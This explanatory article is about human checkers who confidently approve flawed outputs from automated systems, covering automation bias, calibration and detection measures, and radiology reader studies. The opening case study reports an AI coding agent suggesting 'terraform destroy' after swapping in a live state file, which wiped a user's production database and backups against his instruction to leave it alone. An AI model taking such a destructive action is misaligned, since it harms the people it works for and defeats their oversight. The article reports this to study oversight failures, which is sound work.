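# Confident approval of flawed outputs by human checkers of automated systems

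## What is a confident wrong approval, and how is it measured?

Automated systems now draft many decisions that a person must approve before they take effect. For example, a radiologist signs off on a scan that software has already analysed, or a programmer accepts code or a command that an AI model generated. The person is there to catch the system's mistakes and often does, but people also approve wrong outputs, and sometimes they feel sure when they do. The EU's AI Act relies on this kind of check. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes Article 14(4) of the Act, under which the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically, and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

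*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, describes a case that shows how such a check can fail. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs an online teaching community, was setting up a new website with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running code, and Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists everything it manages in a "state file", and the command "terraform destroy" deletes everything on that list. The list on Grigorev's new laptop was empty, so the agent began to build duplicates of things that already existed. He stopped it and told it to delete the duplicates and leave the live system alone. During the clean-up, the agent unpacked an archive from his old computer, and Grigorev did not notice that this replaced the empty list with the one for the live system. The agent then suggested running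 "terraform destroy" instead of deleting items one at a time.

A command deleted Alexey Grigorev's live database, which held years of course data, along with its automatic backups. Amazon's cloud service had a hidden copy, which took a day to restore. Grigorev told a reader under his own post about the accident that he had seen the command and "was fine with it". He recalled in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, thinking that it made sense.

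This case is limited evidence for two reasons. The agent's permission prompts (requests that a person approve a single action before the agent carries it out) were switched off, so Grigorev gave his approval in conversation rather than through a formal request. Also, the only evidence of how sure he felt is his own later account. Nobody asked him at the time how likely he thought the command was to be safe.

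### The checker's task and its errors

A checker is a person who must accept, change or reject an automated system's output before it takes effect. The output is either flawed or sound, which leaves four possible results, if changing an output counts as rejecting it:

| | Flawed output | Sound output |
|---|---|---|
| Checker approves | Wrong approval | Correct approval |
| Checker rejects | Correct rejection | Needless rejection |

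Grigorev made both kinds of mistake in one session. Before the accident, the agent advised him to keep the new website in a separate Terraform project, and he needlessly rejected this sound advice.

A wrong approval is any approval of a flawed output. False assurance is a wrong approval in which the checker feels sure that the output is sound. Many other wrong approvals come from checkers who were guessing, hurrying or not looking.

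Researchers have mostly studied wrong approvals under the name of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. The usual formal definition comes from Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who wrote that people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on biased hiring software). A heuristic is a mental shortcut. A related idea, complacency, means watching an automated system less closely than its possible failures warrant. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of both, describes complacency as occurring when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

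Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A checker can make either one by approving the system's output. Approving a false "all clear" is an omission error, and approving a false alarm is a commission error.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both how often students let a dangerous prescription stand and how often they withheld a safe medicine. They gave 120 senior medical students nine patient scenarios, each with a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The prescribing software gave no alerts in three scenarios, correctly flagged the dangerous medicine in three, and missed it but flagged a safe one in the other three. Without alerts, students let the dangerous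 prescription stand in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%, and faulty ones raised it to 77.8%. Students withheld the safe medicine in 7.4% of scenarios without alerts and in 64.3% when a false alert had flagged it. They had a drug reference throughout and were instructed to always double-check against it. Lyell and colleagues did not measure how confident the students were, so these error rates do not measure false assurance.

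The word "over-reliance" is very common in discussions of such results. Parasuraman and Riley define misuse of automation as over-reliance on it, and disuse as the neglect of automation that would have helped. Alberdi (2009) objects that the word implies a cause. People who use a computer aid can go wrong through several mechanisms, and anyone who assumes the cause is excessive reliance will choose training or new procedures that leave the other causes unaddressed. Grigorev's accident supports this to some degree. He told readers that he had "over-relied on the AI agent", but by his own account the decisive fact was that he did not know the list had changed. More suspicion would have helped him only if it had led him to look at the list.

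### Trust, confidence and the act of approving

Trust is how reliable the checker thinks the system is. Confidence is how likely the checker thinks it is that their own approval or rejection of a particular output is right. Approval is an action the checker takes. The evidence is against inferring any one of these from the others.

People can follow an automated aid into error even when they underestimate its accuracy. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students worked through simulated flights, tracking a target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct. Participants knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and map never did. Afterwards, they estimated the accuracy of its instructions at about 82%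 on average, so they trusted it less than it deserved. Yet on the six occasions when the instruments contradicted the aid's instructions, they followed the aid 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times, and only one participant never did. Skitka asked about trust at the end of the session and did not ask how sure participants were of each response, so we don't know how many of these commission errors were also false assurance.

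The literature uses the word "confidence" for at least two beliefs. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' software, recounts a 1992 finding by Lee and Moray that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust their own ability to do the job by hand. People have this self-confidence before they reach a verdict, and it can be low even when they are highly confident in the verdict itself. A doctor who doubts her own reading of a slide may therefore defer to the software, and then feel quite certain of the diagnosis because she trusts the software.

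Deferring does not always make people more confident, though. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, gave people diagnostic tasks with differing amounts of help. Participants' confidence matched their accuracy most closely when they worked without help. Those who handed over the judgement became overconfident, while those who also handed over remembering the facts became underconfident. Knowing only that someone took the system's advice is therefore not enough to tell how confident they felt.

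Many systems also display a confidence score, which describes the system's certainty rather than the checker's. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve logic puzzles with AI advice. Participants accepted advice more readily when the system expressed high confidence, even when the advice was wrong. Researchers have to measure separately what the checker believes after reading the score.

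People sometimes approve a wrong output without much belief that it is right. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Someone who leaves a mistake alone because fixing it is a nuisance may not have judged it to be right. An engineer at Amazon told Nolan that people had become so reliant on AI that they had essentially stopped reviewing the code. If one of them approves a faulty change without reviewing it, the approval is wrong and may do as much damage as any other, but it doesn't show that the person was confident in the change. To identify false confidence, a researcher has to ask checkers how confident they are in each verdict before they learn the outcome.

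The remedy depends on why the checker approved the flawed output. A checker who clicks without looking may need fewer requests or more time. One who looked, understood the output or felt that they did, and approved it with conviction will not use extra time, because they see nothing more to check. Feeling that one understands how something works in more detail than one does is called the illusion of explanatory depth.

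### Counting wrong approvals

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are flawed. A checker approves 30 of the 50 flawed outputs and 930 of the 950 sound ones. Several measures of the checker's performance give quite different results.

The most direct is the share of flawed outputs that the checker approves:

P(approve | flawed) = flawed outputs approved ÷ all flawed outputs = 30 ÷ 50 = 60%

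The vertical bar means "given that". This is the rate at which the check fails when there is something to catch.

To get from wrong approvals to false assurance, one needs the share of those wrong approvals that the checker made with high confidence:

P(high confidence | approve, flawed) = confident wrong approvals ÷ all wrong approvals

If the checker felt sure of all 30, this share is 100%. If they felt sure of 10 and approved the other 20 without feeling sure, it is 33%. Multiplying this share by the first figure gives the share of all flawed outputs that end in false assurance, which is 60% for the checker who felt sure of all 30 and 20% for the one who felt sure of 10. These figures depend on where the researcher sets the cut-off for "high" confidence, so studies with different cut-offs are hard to compare.

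The chance that an approved output is flawed is another thing again:

P(flawed | approve) = flawed outputs approved ÷ all outputs approved = 30 ÷ 960 = 3.1%

Sixty per cent sounds like a useless check, and 3.1% sounds like a fairly safe one. They describe the same person on the same day. The second figure is low mostly because flaws were scarce to begin with: before anyone checked anything, 5% of the outputs were flawed. Bayes' rule makes the dependence explicit:

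P(flawed | approve) = P(approve | flawed) × P(flawed) ÷ [P(approve | flawed) × P(flawed) + P(approve | sound) × P(sound)]

If a checker always approves 60% of flawed outputs and 98% of sound ones, the share of approvals that are wrong, P(flawed | approve), depends on how many outputs are flawed. It is about 0.3% when 5 in 1,000 are flawed and 38% when 500 are. In practice the checker's approval rates would probably change too, since people watch less well for things that seldom happen. P(flawed | approve) is the relevant figure for someone who must live with the approved outputs, while P(approve | flawed) is the relevant one for someone who wants to know whether the human check works.

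### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that prove right. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a review of how people judge their own thinking, offers a simple example: someone who believes that they got 75% of the answers right, and did, is calibrated. For confidence ratings on individual verdicts, Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give a formula. Sort the verdicts into groups by stated confidence, and then compute

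C = (1/N) × Σ Nⱼ (fⱼ − cⱼ)²

where N is the total number of verdicts, Nⱼ the number in group j, fⱼ the confidence that the person stated for that group and cⱼ the share of the group that proved right. A perfectly calibrated person scores zero.

If the checker in the example had been 97% sure of every approval, their calibration would be excellent. Of the 960 approvals, 930 were right, or 96.9%, so C would be practically zero. Yet the checker would also have been 97% sure of the 30 wrong approvals, so their confidence would not distinguish those from the 930 right ones.

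A checker can be perfectly calibrated without detecting any flawed outputs. Suppose 95% of 1,000 outputs are sound, and a checker approves all 1,000 without reading them, reporting 95% confidence each time. The checker's confidence matches the share of approvals that are correct, but the checker has approved all 50 flawed outputs.

What both of them lack is discrimination. The word covers two related abilities: telling flawed outputs from sound ones, and being less sure of one's wrong verdicts than of one's right ones. For the second, *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* uses about the simplest measure there is:

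Discrimination = average confidence when right − average confidence when wrong

Fleming and Lau give a counterpart to the calibration formula, which they call resolution:

R = (1/N) × Σ Nⱼ (cⱼ − c)²

Here c is the share of all verdicts that proved right. R is zero for anyone who states the same confidence every time, and it grows as the person sorts right and wrong verdicts into different confidence groups. C and R are both terms in the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one). The score equals c(1 − c) + C − R, and lower is better. A person can therefore improve it by matching confidence to results or by better sorting right and wrong verdicts into different confidence groups.

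Consider a third checker, who approves exactly the same 960 outputs as the first but feels differently about them. This one is 99% sure of 860 approvals, 9 of which are wrong, and 79% sure of the other 100, of which 21 are wrong. Calibration is again nearly perfect. But suppose that a colleague has time to look again at 100 approvals, and catches every error among them:

| Checker | Flawed outputs approved | Confidence when right minus when wrong | Errors that a second look at 100 approvals finds |
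|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp, 95% sure of everything | 50 of 50 | 0 points | about 5 of 50 |
| 97% sure of every approval | 30 of 50 | 0 points | about 3 of 30 |
| 99% sure of 860 approvals, 79% sure of 100 | 30 of 50 | 12 points | 21 of 30 |

The colleague has to choose at random among the approvals of the rubber stamp and the uniformly sure checker, but can use the third checker's doubts to decide where to look. Doubt is useful when the checker is less sure about flawed outputs than about sound ones, which is discrimination, and when the checker's stated confidence matches how often they are right, which is calibration.

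Discrimination is harder to do without than calibration. Fleming and Lau describe an imaginary quiz-taker who answers 60% of questions correctly and is 90% sure of every right answer and 80% sure of every wrong one. She is far too confident, so her calibration is poor. But anyone who knew her habits could pick out every mistake, because she is 80% sure only when she is wrong. A rubber-stamping checker's confidence doesn't show which approvals are wrong.

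Fleming and Lau call high confidence in a wrong answer a "type 2 false alarm". False assurance is a type 2 false alarm in which the wrong answer is an approval. Fleming and Lau warn against the common shortcut of asking for a single rating at the end of a session ("how well do you think you did?"), because it cannot separate general overconfidence from a failure to notice one's own errors. They also warn against another common shortcut, simple correlations between confidence and accuracy, because these shift when a person merely tends to give high ratings.

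### Sensitivity and threshold

The checker's verdicts, like their confidence, can separate flawed outputs from sound ones well or badly. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats human oversight as a signal detection task, in which a person tries to pick out a signal (here, a flaw) from a noisy background. Flawed outputs look more suspicious to the checker on average, but some look fine, and some sound outputs look suspicious.

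Two quantities describe the checker. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how far apart the two groups look. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it as the distance between the averages of the two bell curves, in standard deviations. The threshold, written c (unrelated to the c of the last formulas), is how suspicious an output must look before the checker rejects it. Researchers estimate both from the rejection rates:

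d′ = z(share of flawed outputs rejected) − z(share of sound outputs rejected)

c = −½ × [z(share of flawed outputs rejected) + z(share of sound outputs rejected)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The checker in the example rejects 40% of flawed outputs and 2.1% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 1.1. The d′ shows a real ability to see flaws. The positive c shows a strong lean towards approval. (The sign depends on what counts as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats correct advice as the signal, so there a negative c marks someone inclined to accept.)

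A rise in rejections can come from either quantity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, points out that a judge's accuracy can change because the judge tells sound outputs from flawed ones better or because it rejects more readily, and that the two call for opposite responses from a designer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same criticism of studies of human users that report only accuracy and agreement rates. In the example, the checker gave the right verdict on 930 sound and 20 flawed outputs, 950 in all. The rubber stamp also scores 950, so accuracy alone can't distinguish a person who stops 20 flawed outputs from one who reads nothing.

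Low sensitivity may not be the checker's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists things that keep a person from noticing the relevant cues, including a badly designed interface and too little time. Grigorev taught Terraform for a living, so he had the skill to see what was wrong, but he never saw the cue, which was a changed list in a folder.

Sensitivity also limits how useful a checker's doubt can be. Fleming and Lau point out that someone who cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones at all is right only by luck, and so cannot know which of their verdicts are right. Their preferred measure, meta-d′, accounts for this. It is the d′ that a person with perfect insight into their own judgements would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence. If meta-d′ is 70% of d′, then 30% of the evidence behind the verdicts was lost when the person rated their confidence. Comparing the two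 measures distinguishes a checker who can barely tell flawed outputs from sound ones from a checker who can tell them apart well but ignores that evidence when reporting confidence.

### When relying on a system is reasonable

A checker who sometimes approves a flawed output is not necessarily doing anything wrong. Checking takes time, and suspicion leads checkers to reject some sound outputs. Relying on a system is reasonable when, given what the checker can know at the time, the expected harm is lower than with the available alternatives.

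Signal detection theory turns this into a rule for placing the threshold. Let the strength of the evidence be the number of times likelier it is to come from a flawed output than from a sound one. The checker should reject when that number exceeds

[P(sound) ÷ P(flawed)] × [cost of a needless rejection ÷ cost of a wrong approval]

In the example, sound outputs outnumber flawed ones 19 to 1. If the two mistakes are equally bad, rejection is the better choice only when the evidence favours a flaw by more than 19 to 1. On the standard assumption of two equally wide bell curves, the example checker's threshold is about 7.6 to 1. That is the best choice if a wrong approval is about two and a half times as bad as a needless rejection. The same threshold is reckless if a wrong approval is fifty times as bad, as it might be with a missed tumour, so the 30 errors alone are not enough to judge the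 checker's behaviour.

A system's warning or all-clear is also evidence, and a sensible person uses it. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best strategy then involves two thresholds. The person should need less evidence of their own to conclude that there is a problem when the system has flagged one, and more when it has not. A person who does this will agree with the system more often than if they had judged alone. This is reasonable, and becomes automation bias only when the person shifts further than the system's record justifies or ignores better evidence that is available.

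Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on the effort it takes. Suppose a proportion p of outputs are flawed, a check catches a proportion h of the flaws, each flaw does harm L, and each check takes effort k, measured in the same units as L. Ignoring needless rejections, checking is worthwhile when p × h × L is greater than k. With the example's figures of 5% for p and 40% for h, the harm from a flaw has to be more than fifty times the effort of a check. Much office work falls below that threshold, but deleting a database is well above it. Grigorev stood to lose years of data, and reading the list of what was about to be deleted would have taken minutes. Relying on the agent was therefore unwise in that instance, even if the agent was almost always right.

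### Two standards of comparison

A count of wrong approvals cannot by itself show that the system has misled anyone. The first comparison to make is between aided checkers and similar people working unaided. In the prescribing experiment, students with faulty alerts missed the dangerous medicine 77.8% of the time, while students with no alerts missed it 49.1% of the time. The faulty alerts account for the difference of about 29 percentage points.

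The same figures give a rough estimate of how often the software would have to fail before students did better without it. If their behaviour stayed the same, the alerts would reduce missed dangers overall unless they failed in more than about 59% of cases. But the alerts would cause students to withhold more safe medicines overall if false alerts appeared in more than about 4% of cases, because correct alerts did almost nothing to prevent that error. Whether the students were right to rely on the software depends on which way it tends to fail and how much worse it is to give a dangerous drug than to withhold a useful one.

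Some researchers use a stricter version of the unaided comparison. They record a person's own verdict, then show the system's advice and count how often wrong advice leads the person to change a correct verdict. *Stuck on Suggestions* traces this measure to a review by Goddard and colleagues. The measure isolates the harm done by the advice, but it changes the task, since people who must commit to an answer first may look harder than they would at work.

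The other comparison is with the system running alone, which studies leave out too often. Designers often build these systems to outperform human experts, who then, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) observes, end up overseeing them. A person can then beat their own unaided score by agreeing with everything. *Beyond AI advice* finds in its model that leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate. An improvement over the unaided person therefore shows that the system is useful, but not that the checker is.

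Skitka's flight experiment allows both comparisons, although the report includes only one of them. Out of 100 events, students without the aid responded correctly to 83.68 on average, and students with it to 88.67. The aid helped overall, even though students who had it missed more of the six events that it failed to announce (2.44 on average, against 0.18 for the unaided students). But the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a device that always followed the aid would have scored 88. The students' supervision therefore added two thirds of one event on average.

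## How often do radiologists accept wrong AI findings, and how sure are they?

Radiology offers better evidence on wrong approvals than most fields do, because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows whether an image contained disease, and researchers can give the same image to the same reader with and without AI. Radiologists also have a lot of AI to check, since US regulators have cleared more than 1,100 radiology devices, roughly three quarters of all authorised medical AI (Pesapane, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*). Several experiments show that radiologists accept wrong AI findings. Few of them report how sure the radiologists felt, so most published figures show only how often radiologists approved wrong findings, and only a handful bear on false assurance.

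### What the software shows the radiologist

Many of the experiments use mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Radiologists classify these with the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which Gommers (2026) describes in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a doctoral thesis on the Dutch screening programme. Category 1 means no sign of cancer, 2 a benign finding, 3 a finding that typically needs follow-up, 4 a suspicious finding and 5 a finding that strongly suggests cancer. Category 0 means the images are inconclusive. The Dutch programme does not use category 3 and recalls women in categories 0, 4 and 5 for more tests.

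Software can mark a suspicious area, score that mark or the whole examination, or suggest a BI-RADS category. Scores are easy to misread. Pesapane warns that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. The absence of a mark is also an output, because it amounts to an all-clear.

Radiologists also miss cancers without any software. In 2024, the Dutch screening programme screened 874,391 women without AI and found 6,303 breast cancers. According to Gommers, about 2,200 more are diagnosed each year within two years of a negative result, roughly one in four of the total. Some of these were invisible on the mammogram or had not yet started to grow. So when a radiologist using AI misses a cancer, the AI did not necessarily cause the miss.

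### Wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when the suggested category is wrong. They had 27 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of what looked like an AI system. The system was a pretence, so the researchers controlled when it erred. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers some reason to rely on it. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The readers gave the correct category this often:

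| Readers | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the AI suggested the wrong category, they still chose a wrong one more than half the time.

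These figures count all wrong ratings, regardless of how confident the readers were, although Dratsch and colleagues also had them rate their confidence. The figures are only an upper limit on how often readers followed the bad advice, since a reader could reject the suggested category and choose another wrong one. A wrong category does not always harm the patient, because under the Dutch rules a woman goes home whether the radiologist chooses category 1 or 2.

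A simulated AI that errs on 30% of cases is useful for some purposes. Good real systems err less often and tend to err on difficult images, so a researcher who waits for natural errors collects few of them and struggles to tell whether the AI misled a reader or the case was hard. Dratsch and colleagues obtained 324 readings with wrong advice from only 27 people, enough to show that a wrong suggestion can lead even a veteran away from the correct answer.

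The experiment cannot show how often this happens in a clinic. Readers might defer more, and with better reason, to a system that is wrong once in fifty cases than to one that is wrong once in three. The radiologists also saw suggestions during every reading, so the table compares different mammograms and does not show how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 misleading cases without them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes evidence from simulated reading experiments as a "signal" that still needs proper testing.

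Two studies include the missing comparison, and both found a milder effect among experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. On the scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

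In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, readers diagnosed each X-ray before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. These losses are much smaller than the gaps in Dratsch's table, possibly because readers are less willing to give up an answer they have already committed to. Neither study shows how sure readers were of their final wrong answers. The aneurysm readers rated how suspicious a scan looked, which is related to confidence but doesn't measure how sure they were of their own judgment.

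Experience seems to help in all of these studies, though not always enough. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports another mammography simulation, in which junior readers made biased decisions on 41.7% of the cases where researchers had manipulated the AI's output. Senior readers did so on about one in six, but that was when they also had heatmaps of the image areas that influenced the AI.

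### Cancers that the software missed

A radiologist can examine and reject a false mark, but when software misses a cancer, nothing on the screen prompts a second look. A University of Nottingham team led by Yan Chen studied both kinds of mistake with a real product and published the results in the journal Radiology in July 2026. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the same experiment, describes ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The tool marked any region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many of the tool's mistakes, with 14 cases in which it missed the cancer and another 14 in which it raised a false alarm.

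On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Because the same people read the same images with and without AI, this is much stronger evidence of harm than the gap in Dratsch's table. The experiment recorded accuracy, reading time and gaze, so it measured wrong approvals but not how sure readers were that the woman was healthy.

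Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the readers correctly did not recall, rose from 21% without AI marks to 39% with false ones. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why. The AI put three marks on a normal mammogram, with scores of only 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read the images without AI, but only two did after seeing the marks. The low scores may have reassured them, even though the researchers counted the marks as false alarms.

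Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that radiologists' scepticism towards AI marks is reasonably well calibrated, but that may be too generous. The readers recalled fewer women with missed cancers and fewer with false alarms. Both results would follow if readers had simply become more willing to call any case normal, without any special skill at spotting bad marks. The low scores could have caused this shift, as could the order of the sessions, since every reader saw the cases without AI first.

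The eye tracking showed small changes. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with AI and 0.47 without. Their fixations were also slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds against 0.56, almost certainly on the false alarms. The conference abstract reports the difference for that group, and a passage from the Radiology article that Hall quotes describes "a quicker, more superficial review" of false-positive marks. AuntMinnie instead reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers.

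Pesapane writes that eye tracking explained the mechanism, because readers searched less when the screen reassured them. But a 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half of the detected cancers. Searching less is also not always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 screening radiologists, who looked at 9.5% of the breast area with AI and 11.1% without it. They distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better with AI because they spent more of their time on the relevant areas.

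Eye tracking gives an indirect hint of how sure radiologists are. Researchers sort missed cancers into search errors, where the reader's eyes never rested on the cancer; recognition errors, where they rested on it briefly; and decision errors, where the reader looked at it for some time and still did not recall the woman. In the same experiment, decision errors made up 57.2% of the misses without AI and 70.8% with it, though chance could explain the difference (p = .10). So in most of the misses, the radiologist had looked at the cancer and dismissed it. That is closer to false assurance than a failure to look would be, but a radiologist can also dismiss a shadow while feeling quite unsure.

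### How sure the readers were

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays. They first looked at each image alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, and finally gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it. Three quarters of the advice was right. To explain its advice, the AI showed some physicians a box around the abnormality and others similar images from past cases.

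When the advice was right, physicians who saw the box were correct 92.8% of the time, and those who saw past cases 85.3%. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. About three quarters of the diagnoses made with wrong advice were therefore wrong, even though every physician had first seen the image without help.

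The press release lists accuracy, time, perceived usefulness and "simple trust" (how quickly a physician sided with or against the advice) as outcomes, but not the confidence ratings. The box made physicians agree faster, even when the advice was wrong. Fast agreement may come from haste as easily as from conviction, so it cannot replace a confidence rating. The experiment's published accuracy figures are evidence about wrong approvals.

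In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents in Romania examined mammograms of 223 breasts and gave each breast a BI-RADS category and a confidence score from 1 to 5. At least four weeks later, they reviewed the same images while seeing their earlier answers and the output of an AI tool. Across 2,230 readings, the residents changed the category in 9.7% and their confidence score in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. The share of readings with a confidence score of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%.

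In 325 readings, the residents changed their confidence but kept the same category. Required to choose a reason for every change, they said in 271 of these readings that they trusted the AI over their first judgement, and in only 18 that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. The figures also imply that the AI had reported no findings in 200 of the 325. So an all-clear, the kind of output that caused the harm in Nottingham, can change how sure a reader feels without pointing them to new evidence.

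These results do not establish that the residents' added confidence was false. Cîrlig and colleagues compared the readings with categories agreed by two specialists, not with biopsy results or follow-up. Exact agreement with the specialists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6% after the residents saw the AI's output, which makes their added confidence look undeserved. But the residents improved on the most important cases, the breasts that the specialists placed in category 4 or 5. They also chose 4 or 5 for these breasts in 72.0% of readings before seeing the AI's output and in 82.3% afterwards.

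The study also had no comparison group of residents who repeated the readings without AI, and people may become more confident simply by seeing their own answer a second time. Calibration can't be computed from the confidence scores, because a score of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular probability. Discrimination would be easier to measure, but Cîrlig and colleagues report confidence and agreement separately.

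The study that comes closest to detecting false assurance used written case histories rather than images. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians and medical trainees four case histories each and asked whether they would refer the child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, software underlined relevant behaviours in the text and suggested a diagnosis. Participants then rated their confidence in their decision as "not confident" (scored 0), "confident" (1) or "very confident" (2).

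Average confidence was 1.33 with the software and 1.09 without it. The paper's discussion section calls this difference significant, but the p-value of .058 is slightly above the usual threshold of .05. Accuracy was lower with the software (57.1%) than without it (66.7%), though that difference could easily be due to chance. The results therefore provide no evidence that any extra confidence was justified.

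The software's suggestion was wrong in only ten of the decisions. Participants got four of the ten right, and their confidence averaged 1.40, compared with 1.31 when the suggestion was right. Their confidence should have been lower if they were picking up on the software's mistakes. Trainees made four of these decisions and got all four wrong. Their confidence averaged 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.50, which on this scale is possible only if three people were "confident" and one was "very confident". Trainees who worked without the software had an average confidence of 0.70.

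If those trainees reached their wrong decisions by following the wrong suggestion, these are four recorded instances of false assurance, too few to estimate how common it is. The cases were also hard for reasons unrelated to the software. One of the two misleading histories included, by oversight, a sentence stating that the child had autism, and three of the six participants who read it without the software still got the case wrong.

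Language models add a complication because they give reasons along with their answers. In a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026, Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers evaluate 100 chest cases with help from two OpenAI models. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that GPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases, while the older GPT-4o, working from the images themselves, was right in 27%.

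Better-written rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions and more likely to accept wrong ones. The odds ratio for accepting wrong suggestions was 1.71, which would raise an acceptance rate of 30% to about 42%. In one case, four of five readers accepted a wrong diagnosis of synovial sarcoma for a chest tumour. GPT-4o or GPT-5 had made the diagnosis and given a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality.

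Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), and so did readers with more confidence (0.80). The second result fits the Romanian data, where residents changed something in 76.7% of the readings they had first given a confidence of 1, but in only 5.3% of those they had given a 5. People who feel sure of their own view are harder to persuade, whether the advice is right or wrong. These confidence findings don't show how sure the readers who accepted a wrong suggestion felt after reading a persuasive argument for it.

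Researchers could learn more from data they already have. Many reader studies, including the eye-tracking experiment by Gommers and colleagues, ask radiologists to score how suspicious each mammogram looks, and use the scores to compute overall accuracy. A very low score on a cancer the reader missed indicates that the reader was confident in the wrong answer. Comparing readers' scores with and without AI, on cancers the AI missed, would show whether the software makes readers more confident in their mistakes or only makes the mistakes more frequent.

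### Why AI can help on average and still mislead

Radiologists can do better with AI overall even if they accept some of its wrong findings. The best evidence for this comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national screening programme that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and that one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 while two read those that scored 10. The radiologists also used the AI to help detect cancers.

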